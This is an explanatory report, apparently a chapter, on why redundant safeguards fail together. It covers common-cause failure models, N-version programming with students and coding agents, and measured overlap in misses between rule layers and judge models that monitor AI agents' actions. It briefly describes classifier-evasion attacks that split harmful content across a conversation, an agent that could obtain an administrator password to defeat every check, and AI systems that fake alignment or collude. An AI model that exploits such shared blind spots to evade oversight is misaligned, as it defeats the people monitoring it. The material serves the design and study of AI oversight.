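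Newer models still share errors, at least on matters of interpretation. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked three current models to diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from mathematics lessons. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human experts' settled view at only 0.52 to 0.60. All three diagnosed conceptual gaps too readily. In one extract the recording cut off the pupil's answer, and the experts declined to make a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. The experts initially disagreed on 29 extracts, so their settled view could also be wrong, but no vote among the models would correct a shared bias of this kind.

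### Asking one model many times

Agreement among repeated answers from one model is weaker evidence than agreement among several models. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers to each medical question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on more than half the questions in three standard test sets, and the shares of these unanimous answers that were wrong in the three sets were 13.4, 17.7 and 22.3 per cent. On a set of expert-level questions, where the model did little better than guessing, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

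Even so, immediate agreement was a better sign than late agreement. When the eight answers differed, the system retrieved documents and tried again until they matched. On the first test set, answers that became unanimous only in the fourth round were wrong 58 per cent of the time. This pattern is the opposite of the fall in the line-up example, probably because the model's answers tend to match at once on easy questions. None of the studies here found unanimous answers less accurate than divided ones, but they do support the idea of a ceiling.

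Wang and colleagues also challenged each unanimous answer by retrieving documents that argued against it. The majority changed on 14 to 27 per cent of the wrong answers and on 3 to 6 per cent of the correct ones. A change was therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that an answer was correct, because most wrong answers didn't change either.

Larger models can be just as consistent when they are wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On 77 per cent of graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent of these consistent answers were wrong. A smaller model answered less consistently and was slightly more accurate.

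### When agreement between models is useful

The strongest evidence for trusting agreement comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different developers each answered a problem once without seeing the others' work. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, all four agreed 85 per cent of the time, and when they agreed they were right 99.5 per cent of the time. Selecting among candidate solutions by agreement also did at least as well as four models trained specifically to check answers.

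Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Kohli's disappears when we compare how much unanimity changes the odds that an answer is right. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio of unanimity, which is the odds that a unanimous answer is right divided by the odds that the panel is right overall.

| Panel and task | Right overall | Right when unanimous | Likelihood ratio of unanimity |
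|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs | 72.0% | 90.9% | 3.9 |
| Liu, four models, competition mathematics | 95.6% | 99.5% | 9 |
| Liu, four models, school mathematics | 97.3% | 98.5% | 1.8 |
| Liu, four models, graduate science | 36.9% | 76.9% | 5.7 |
| Liu, four models, ten-option general knowledge | 45.8% | 70.2% | 2.8 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 sampled 50 times, graduate science | 48% | 52% (at least 80% of samples agree) | 1.2 |

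Unanimity raises the odds in every row, but by at most a factor of about 9, and that figure is based on only about two unanimous errors. The unanimous mathematics answers are so reliable mainly because the models were already right on 95.6 per cent of the problems.

Liu describes a "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which all the models agree on the same wrong answer. It was 0.4 per cent for competition mathematics and 3 per cent for graduate science. These are shares of all questions, including those on which the models disagreed. The models were unanimous on only 26 of the 198 science questions, and 6 of those 26 answers were marked wrong. Two of the six were correct but in an unexpected format. In one of the real errors, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram.

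The number of possible answers also matters. On a set of 30 very hard competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the panel was right 43 per cent of the time but never unanimously wrong. On the ten-option questions its accuracy was similar, at 46 per cent, but it was unanimously wrong on 14 per cent. When there are many possible wrong answers, models that all get a question wrong usually give different answers, and their disagreement is a sign of error.

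A safeguard that reports only "clear" or "alarm" has no such protection, because every miss looks the same. The company could learn more from two judge models by asking each to list the customer records the agent touched and what it did to them. The lists would differ if the models misread the transcript in different ways, but they would still match if both models overlooked the same write.

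## How one cause defeats several safeguards

When several checks agree, the confidence they justify depends largely on how often one cause disables them all. Engineers in other industries know such common-cause failures well, and *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes several. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which track position and motion, with identical hardware and software. On one launch, a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit then shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. Britain's air traffic control service once lost its main flight server and the standby together because both ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights.

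### Estimating the shared fraction

The simplest way to put a number on this risk is the *beta-factor model*. It divides each component's failures into those that are its own and those that it shares with every other component in the group. The shared fraction is $\beta$. If each of two channels fails on a fraction $Q$ of demands, both fail with probability

$$\beta Q+\big[(1-\beta)Q\big]^2.$$

Suppose each of two channels fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and 5 per cent of those failures have a shared cause that disables both. The shared cause then disables both channels on 5 demands in 100,000. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than 1 in a million. The two channels therefore fail together on about 5 demands in 100,000, roughly fifty times the 1 in a million obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

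In this model a third channel adds almost no protection, because the shared cause disables it too, but halving $\beta$ would nearly halve the rate of joint failure. The hidden state in the database example acts the same way. It has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and each check misses about 10 per cent of changes, so roughly a tenth of each check's misses come from the shared cause.

A shared cause doesn't always disable every component. The *multiple-Greek-letter model* therefore adds $\gamma$, the chance that a failure shared by two components reaches a third, and $\delta$, the chance that it then reaches a fourth. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5, a shared cause disables all four channels in a group on about 1.25 demands in 100,000, compared with 5 under the beta-factor model. The *alpha-factor model* groups failure events by how many components they disable,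 so $\alpha_2$ is the share of events that disable exactly two components, $\alpha_3$ the share that disable exactly three, and so on. Analysts can estimate these shares by counting events in plant records.

Most counts of common-cause failures come from nuclear power. The NRC keeps a database of them for American reactors, and the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, pools reports from several countries. The events are rare, so analysts combine data from many plants and have to decide how to count a component that was damaged but still worked. A value of $\beta$ for pumps or diesel generators is of little use for judge models, so a company would have to estimate its own.

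### Two power trains out of four

On 25 July 2006 a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Forsmark-1 reactor in Sweden cut the plant off from the grid and sent a voltage surge through its electrical systems. The reactor had four redundant power trains (parallel sets of emergency electrical equipment), each with a battery-backed supply of the same design. The surge knocked out the supplies in two of them. The diesel generators in those two trains started but could not connect automatically, because connecting required power from the failed supplies. The other two trains kept working and were enough to keep the reactor safe. After about 22 minutes the operators connected the two disconnected diesels by hand.

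The plant had enough redundancy for this disturbance, but the survival of two trains was not evidence that the four were independent. Suppose each train fails on 1 demand in 1,000, independently of the others. Exactly two of the four would then fail together about 6 times in a million. Now suppose instead that 1 demand in 1,000 brings a surge that each train has an even chance of surviving. Exactly two would then fail about 375 times in a million. At these invented rates, losing exactly two trains is about 60 times as probable if the trains share a weakness. The same surge would disable all four trains 1 time in 16.

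If the surviving trains had used a different design, their survival would have been some evidence that the difference helped. But all the trains had the same design, so small differences in load or equipment probably determined which supplies failed.

A company could misread a near miss at its database. Suppose a fault in the software that records commands keeps both the judge model and the log search from detecting an attempted deletion, and the deletion fails only because the credential doesn't permit it. The records are safe, but the incident shows that one fault can make two of the company's safeguards fail.

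A long record without trouble doesn't rule out a shared weakness either. Ashmore and colleagues report that the three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei in June 2020. The crew stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software responsible had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known failure of this kind.

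### Why separately built components fail together

Identical components share their flaws, so an obvious remedy is to have a separate team build each one. In software, this is called *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why even perfectly separate development doesn't make failures independent.

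Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If two teams work separately, their versions fail independently on any given input, so both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. But inputs differ in difficulty. Averaging over them gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p$ is the average failure rate of a single version. The independent figure is $p^2$, and a variance can't be negative. Joint failures are therefore more common than multiplication predicts unless every input that can occur is equally difficult.

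Suppose 90 per cent of inputs have a failure chance of 0.01 and the other 10 per cent have a failure chance of 0.5. Then

$$p=0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.5=0.059,$$

$$E[\theta^2]=0.9\times0.01^2+0.1\times0.5^2\approx0.0251.$$

Multiplying the failure rates gives 0.0035, so the two versions fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This happens because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. Once the first version has failed, there is an 85 per cent chance that the input is hard, and the second version's chance of failing rises from 5.9 to 43 per cent. Adding a third version only halves the rate at which all of them fail, to 0.0125, which is about 60 times the rate for independent failures.

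The error can be much larger when nearly all inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99 per cent of demands cause no version to fail. A single version fails on 0.58 per cent of all demands, and two versions fail together on 0.37 per cent, which is 110 times the figure obtained by multiplying their failure rates. Adding the second version therefore prevents only about a third of the failures.

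This result undermines the calculation for three clear reports even if the checks have no software, supplier or administrator in common. The calculation assumed that the checks' misses are independent once we know that a record has changed. But some changes are harder to detect than others, and several checks may struggle to detect a write buried in a long script even though most easily detect a deletion command in plain view. Suppose each check still misses 1 change in 10 overall, but misses half of the hardest tenth of changes. The likelihood ratio for three clear reports then falls from 970 to about 77.

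### Forcing the methods to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats every version as a draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

$$p_Ap_B+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative here if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* derives the same possible result for redundant hardware.

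The table applies this to the figures above. Each version fails on 5.9 per cent of inputs in every row.

| Which inputs are hard | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| The same tenth of inputs for both | 2.5% | 7.2 times |
| All inputs equally hard | 0.35% | 1 |
| A different tenth for each | 0.11% | 0.31 times |

Moving from the first row to the last makes joint failures 23 times rarer without improving either version.

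The judge model and a comparison with the previous evening's backup might come close to the last row. A write hidden in a script is hard for the judge model to detect, but the comparison doesn't depend on how the agent issued the write. A wrongful edit to one record may be easy for the judge model to detect in the transcript but hard to pick out in the comparison, among the legitimate changes customers made that day. Changes that are both hidden and small would still be hard to detect with either safeguard.

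The company can't assume it has reached the last row. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating difficulty for a new project would take many separately developed versions, which nobody has in practice. The model explains why different methods can help, but the company has to measure how much they do.

### Human programmers and coding agents

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would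 not filter out common faults.

They ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. A discrepancy in any of the 241 output values counted as a failure. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their test statistic implies that about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

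The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of them came from a flaw in the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In a questionnaire, the programmers also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

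Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program once in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
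| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Excess over independence | 10 times | 3.7 times |

The smaller excess in the second column doesn't mean that the agents' failures were closer to independent, because the count treats an input that defeats two programs the same as one that defeats fifteen. The 21 agent-written programs that failed at all form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems.

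One geometrical mistake caused most of this. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for over half of the single-program total. Without it the average would be about 173, so much of the apparent gain comes from outvoting that program. Voting removed isolated mistakes but not the one that many programs shared.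 The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number of joint failures within each language.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs in the 1986 experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably worse than some individual programs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured how much of that gain it delivered. Voting among three programs delivered 43 per cent of the gain. When all three programs came from one model, it delivered only 27 per cent, and using five programs from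 one model did no better. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

The overlap was larger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a problem for safeguards, because the harmful actions that get past one check are also likely to be unusual.

It isn't clear whether better models will have more independent failures. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their set of twelve had more distinctive failure patterns, although most of the twelve were small or fairly old. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a study by Goel and colleagues that found models' errors become more alike as their capabilities rise.

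Testing can also leave shared faults behind. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If the database company tunes its judge model and log search on the same planted changes until both catch them all, the changes they still miss may mostly be ones that neither was tuned to catch. Each check would look better alone, but the two could share a larger fraction of their misses.

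### Shared causes around the database

The company can look for shared causes by tracing what each safeguard depends on. The table lists five shared causes that could affect the credential, the judge model and the staff's search of the audit log.

| Shared cause | How several safeguards could fail |
|---|---|
| Policy text | The company's definition of "customer records" omits a table of loyalty points. The credential leaves the table writable, the judge accepts changes to it, and the log search skips it. |
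| Base model | The agent and the judge run on the same model. The agent mistakes old records for duplicates, and the judge makes the same mistake. |
| Parser | One program converts commands into the form that the judge and the log search read. It cuts off long commands, so neither check receives the part that deletes records. |
| Administrator account | One account can change permissions, edit the judge's instructions and erase log entries. Anyone who gets its password can defeat all three safeguards, and so can an agent that finds it. |
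| False belief about the environment | Somebody has labelled the live database as a test copy. The agent therefore gets a credential with write access, the judge treats deletions as harmless, and nobody searches the log. |

Replacing the judge's base model would address only one of these causes. The base model and the parser don't affect the credential, but a wrong policy text or a false label can defeat it along with the other safeguards. Developing the safeguards separately doesn't help with that kind of error. Ashmore and colleagues note that N-version programming can't fix an incorrect requirement, because every version implements it.

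Ghanem lists six kinds of dependency that AI systems may share when they build and check software: training data, model lineage, training procedure, surrounding tools, checking method, and the standard they check against. The list helps explain why models from different developers make many of the same errors. Models from two developers differ in training procedure and perhaps in lineage, but their training data usually overlap because developers draw on much the same public text and code.

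Littlewood and Miller's formula can be applied to the agent and its judge if $\theta_A$ is the chance that the agent makes a harmful mistake in a given situation and $\theta_B$ is the chance that the judge misses it. The covariance is positive if the agent tends to go wrong in situations that the judge also misunderstands. To detect this, Ghanem also proposes dividing the judge's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence.

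Planted changes alone can't reveal this problem. Suppose the judge misses 10 per cent of the deletions that staff plant but 30 per cent of those that the agent attempts by itself. The company's test would then understate the miss rate by a factor of three. A better test would collect harmful actions that the agent attempts in a sandboxed copy of the database, although a well-behaved agent may take a long time to produce enough of them. The wider claim is that AI systems from one source fail together when they build, defend and attack software. Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested across all three roles.

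### Training methods with common weaknesses

A base model can also be a shared cause of failure because of how its developer trained it. Dung and Mai examined which conditions might cause each of seven AI safety techniques to fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. One takes it from human raters, another from an AI system that follows written principles, and the third, weak-to-strong training, from a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a human splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the developer then trains a stronger system on the combined results. Representation engineering adjusts the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

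The table rearranges their results by condition.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | The three feedback techniques, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | The three feedback techniques, representation engineering | |
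| Narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | The three feedback techniques, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | The three feedback techniques, debate | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit current practice, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Combining them would therefore add less protection than combining three independent techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining those two.

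The analysis relies on judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some of the judgements differ between their table and their discussion. In their table, which the table above follows, deception and collusion are not failure conditions for iterated amplification, but in the discussion they write that systems trained this way may be prone to both. They also treat extreme capabilities as a failure condition for Scientist AI in the discussion but mark it as unclear in the table.

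A more basic limit of the table is that it doesn't show whether techniques fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, and two techniques could each fail 1 time in 10 under the same condition, but on different occasions. The table identifies possible common causes, but one can't derive a value of $\beta$ from it.

They also leave out monitoring and other protections around a finished model, so their results are relevant to the database only where they apply to the agent and the judge. Both probably had some form of feedback training, whichever companies made them. If that training generalises badly to an unusual maintenance task, the agent may attempt something harmful just when the judge is least able to recognise it.

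### A simple safeguard beside a complicated one

Very rare joint failures are impractical to measure directly, because estimating a rate near 1 in a million takes millions of trials. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

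In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2011), Littlewood and Rushby found a partial way round this for systems with one complicated channel and one very simple one. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe its design has none.

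For the complicated channel, Littlewood and Rushby use the usual probability $p_A$ that it fails on a demand. For the simple channel, they use the probability $q$ that it contains any relevant flaw. In the worst case, a flawed simple channel fails on every demand that defeats the complicated one. Even then,

$$P(\text{both fail})\le p_A\times q.$$

Multiplying the probabilities works here because a hard demand makes the complicated channel more likely to fail but doesn't affect whether the simple channel has a flaw.

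The read-only credential is a simple channel, unlike the judge model. If the judge misses 1 attempt in 10 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the permissions contain any flaw, the chance that an attempt gets past both is at most 1 in 1,000. The company doesn't have to assume that their misses are unrelated, but it does need good grounds for the 1 in 100, such as a short list of permissions that someone other than the administrator has checked line by line.

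Uncertainty about the two probabilities can make the safeguards dependent again. Suppose the same administrator set up both safeguards, and the company thinks there is an even chance that the work was careless. If it was careful, the judge misses 5 per cent of attempts and the permissions have a 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw. If it was careless, the figures are 15 per cent and 1.9 per cent. The averages are still 10 per cent and 1 per cent, but the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.45 in 1,000.

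The bound also covers only attempts that the simple channel is supposed to stop, so it doesn't apply to a deletion through the infrastructure provider, like the one at PocketOS.

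## How often AI safeguards miss the same actions

Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies only when one safeguard is so simple that it may have no flaws at all. Judge models and long lists of rules aren't that simple, so learning how often they fail together requires giving them the same harmful actions and counting how many get past all of them. Two 2026 studies did this. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested checks on AI agents' actions, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested defences around a chat model.

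### One rule layer and four judges

Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 labelled agent actions: 560 that a safeguard should block, 379 that are harmless, and 180 that deserve only a warning. The study left the warning group out of its error counts. One safeguard was a software layer of about 170 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, such as a command to delete every file on a machine. The other four were judge models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and a model from OpenAI.

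The rules come from software that Yang described in *AgentTrust* (2026). That software sends an action to a judge only when the rules give no clear verdict, so if the rules wrongly allow an action, nobody learns whether a judge would have caught it. In the later study, every safeguard checked every action.

A safeguard could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a human for review. Allowing a harmful action, with or without a warning, counts as a miss because the action runs. If a review counts as a catch, the results for four of the pairs are as follows.

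| Pair | First misses | Second misses | Both miss | Both would miss if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Sonnet and Opus | 17.0% | 10.5% | 8.8% | 1.8% |

Haiku is slightly more accurate than the rules, but it catches far fewer of the harmful actions that Opus misses. Opus missed 59 harmful actions. The rules caught 52 of them, about as many as expected if their misses were unrelated to Opus's. Haiku caught only 30, compared with about 53 if its misses were unrelated to Opus's. Sonnet caught just 3 of the 29 actions that both Haiku and Opus missed.

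### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang summarises such results as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of unrelated safeguards, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would let through the same share of harmful actions as the real stack. If $P$ is the joint miss rate and $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, the number is

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln \bar p}.$$

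For Haiku and Opus, $\bar p$ is 0.105 and $P$ is 0.052, so $n$ is 1.32. For two safeguards, $n$ would be exactly 2 if their misses were unrelated and 1 if they were identical.

The scale can mislead when the safeguards differ in quality. A joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two separate rates, so each stack has a *floor*, the value of $n$ when the safeguards' misses overlap as much as possible. The study included a second, much weaker rule engine that missed 86 per cent of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, but this is little evidence of near-independence because the floor for those pairs was already 1.83 to 1.88. The floor is that high because an engine that misses nearly everything leaves the joint miss rate close to the judge's own, however the misses overlap.

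The main results below count a review as a miss.

| Stack | Floor | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.02–1.17 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Rules and any one judge | 1.01–1.09 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 1.14 | 2.77 |

The last figure is very uncertain because only two actions got past all five safeguards. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.1 to 3.8.

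Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions of the Anthropic models, partly because Opus's provider had sometimes substituted another version, according to the logs. The individual error rates changed a lot. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, while its false alarms on the 379 harmless actions rose from 4 to 76. The pattern of overlap hardly changed, with judge pairs at 1.20 to 1.37 and rule-judge pairs at 1.88 to 2.18. A company could reasonably use this pattern when choosing safeguards, but it would have to measure its own miss rates.

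### Judges from different companies

Using a second judge from another developer seems to reduce the overlap only slightly. Pairs that included the OpenAI judge scored 1.34 to 1.44, against 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic judges. But the OpenAI verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version, so the difference might have had another cause. Yang therefore tested a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 431 of the harmful actions and recorded the version each time. Its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34. The pair with the OpenAI judge scored lowest, although the two developers are in different countries. DeepSeek's judge paired with the rules scored 1.83.

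Other research has found similar overlap between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In one of its datasets, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between the models.

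The tests by Gorbett and colleagues help explain why lowering the correlation gains so little. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest was the overlap expected by chance from the two models' separate error rates. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs, a far wider gap than the one made by changing model family. A company choosing a second judge would usually gain more from an accurate model than from one of a different brand.

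Some of the overlap in Yang's study comes from actions that are hard for every judge, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. Estimates of how much run from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on how one measures difficulty. The rest isn't necessarily a shared blind spot, since the measure may have missed some of the difficulty. The data pointed against the suspicion that judges fail together on disguised commands, but there were too few joint misses on those commands to settle the question.

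What a safeguard examines seems to matter more than who made it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's defences against requests for help with weapons. They combined a classifier that examines the conversation with a probe, a simple classifier that examines the protected model's internal activity, and report that the combination can be more robust than either part. They also compared a pair of classifiers that each covered one side of a conversation with a single classifier that covered both. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the pair over 695,000 queries and 2 in the single classifier over 226,000, about half as many per query. Some attacks had spread the harmful content across both sides of the conversation so that neither looked dangerous alone.

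### Dangerous actions with ordinary text

Much of the rule layer's value depends on the judges catching what it misses. The 560 harmful actions come from three collections. The rule layer missed about 6 per cent of the actions in the two collections that Yang had used to develop or correct the rules. It missed 46 of 87, or 53 per cent, in the third, a set of realistic cloud and software-deployment tasks that the rules were not written for.

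Part of this is a gap in coverage, which more rules can fill. The rest is harder to fix. Yang's second *AgentTrust* report (2026) separates threats identifiable by a fixed piece of text from those that depend on purpose, destination or content. An engineer who reads a stored password to repair a service may type the same command as a thief, so a rule that checks only the command can't allow one and block the other.

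Yang wrote an extra set of rules for cloud systems to test whether better rules would help. Accuracy rose from 40 to 70 per cent on cloud credentials but stayed at 29 per cent on databases, where the Opus judge reached 86 per cent. This result is relevant to the database company because a query that answers a customer's question can use the same tool and tables as one that copies the whole customer table to an outsider.

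The extra rules also cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but on the unfamiliar tasks they didn't prevent any joint misses with any of the four judges. The judges already caught every harmful action that the extra rules newly caught. A company that tracked only the rule layer's accuracy would have recorded a clear improvement, even though its combined protection stayed the same.

The near-independence of rules and judges may not carry over to other kinds of action either. Yang also tested them on 598 risky pieces of code from another research team. Of the 558 that all the judges assessed, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The rule-judge pairs scored only about halfway between their floors and independence, mostly because the same pieces of code were hard for both.

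### Why "no correlation detected" is not independence

The four correlations between the rules' misses and each judge's were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The misses may be unrelated, or 560 actions may be too few to reveal a relationship. Yang tried to distinguish these possibilities with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude any relationship large enough to matter.

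The test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that one safeguard misses an action the other also missed with the odds that it misses an action the other caught. A ratio of 1 means the misses are unrelated. The ratio was 15 for Haiku and Opus, and 0.86 for the rules and Opus (90 per cent interval 0.37 to 1.79). Yang had decided beforehand that a pair would pass if its whole interval lay between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four rule-judge pairs passed. Three of them had so few joint misses that they would have failed even with a measured ratio of exactly 1.

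All four pairs passed a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.3, but so did the OpenAI and Sonnet judges, whose odds ratio was 8.5. Passing it is therefore not evidence of independence, and Yang rejected the test. The rules and judges may well fail independently on these actions, but the study doesn't establish that they do.

### How much two clear reports are worth

Yang doesn't calculate likelihood ratios, but they follow from the counts. Let "clear" mean that a safeguard would let the action run. The likelihood ratio for "this action is harmless" is then the share of harmless actions that every safeguard clears, divided by the share of harmful actions that they all clear. The first share is at most 1 and the second is the joint miss rate, so

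$$\text{likelihood ratio}\le\frac{1}{P}.$$

The table applies this to the counts in which a review is a catch.

| Safeguards that all report "clear" | Harmful actions all of them missed, out of 560 | Likelihood ratio, at most | Limit if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59 | 9.5 | – |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 19 | 90 |
| Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | 26 | 22 | 530 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 62 | 71 |
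| Rules and Opus | 7 | 80 | 71 |

Adding Haiku to Opus doubles the limit, whereas adding the rules multiplies it by more than eight. A third judge has almost no effect.

False alarms lower these ratios only slightly here. Haiku raised 18 on the 379 harmless actions and Opus raised 16, so at least 91 per cent passed both, and their ratio is at least 17.5. The small number of joint misses creates more uncertainty. Converting the study's 95 per cent intervals gives ranges of 14 to 29 for Haiku and Opus, and 39 to about 200 for the rules and Opus. These ranges don't overlap, so the rules clearly pair better with Opus than Haiku does, but the figure of 80 is imprecise.

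Suppose the database company's safeguards perform as these did, and the odds that no customer record changed are 99 to 1 before the company reads their reports. Clear reports from two judges would raise the odds to at most about 1,900 to 1. If the company multiplied the judges' separate miss rates, it would calculate odds of about 8,900 to 1. Clear reports from the rules and Opus would raise the odds to at most 7,900 to 1.

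The rules contribute little on unfamiliar tasks, which these averages obscure. A clear report from the rules alone has a ratio of up to 16 on the two familiar collections, but at most 1.9 on the third. The rules also raised false alarms on 22 per cent of the harmless actions in the third collection, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5, so a clear report there is very weak evidence. Opus missed only one of the 87 harmful actions in that collection, and the rules missed it too.

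### Sending the decision to a human

How reviews are counted matters most for the OpenAI judge, which asked for a review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges asked for one on 2, 12 and 17. Five conclusions changed with the counting rule.

| Finding about the OpenAI judge or its pairs | A review is a catch | A review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
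| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15–0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions it caught that all three Anthropic judges missed | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers of its pairs with other judges | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

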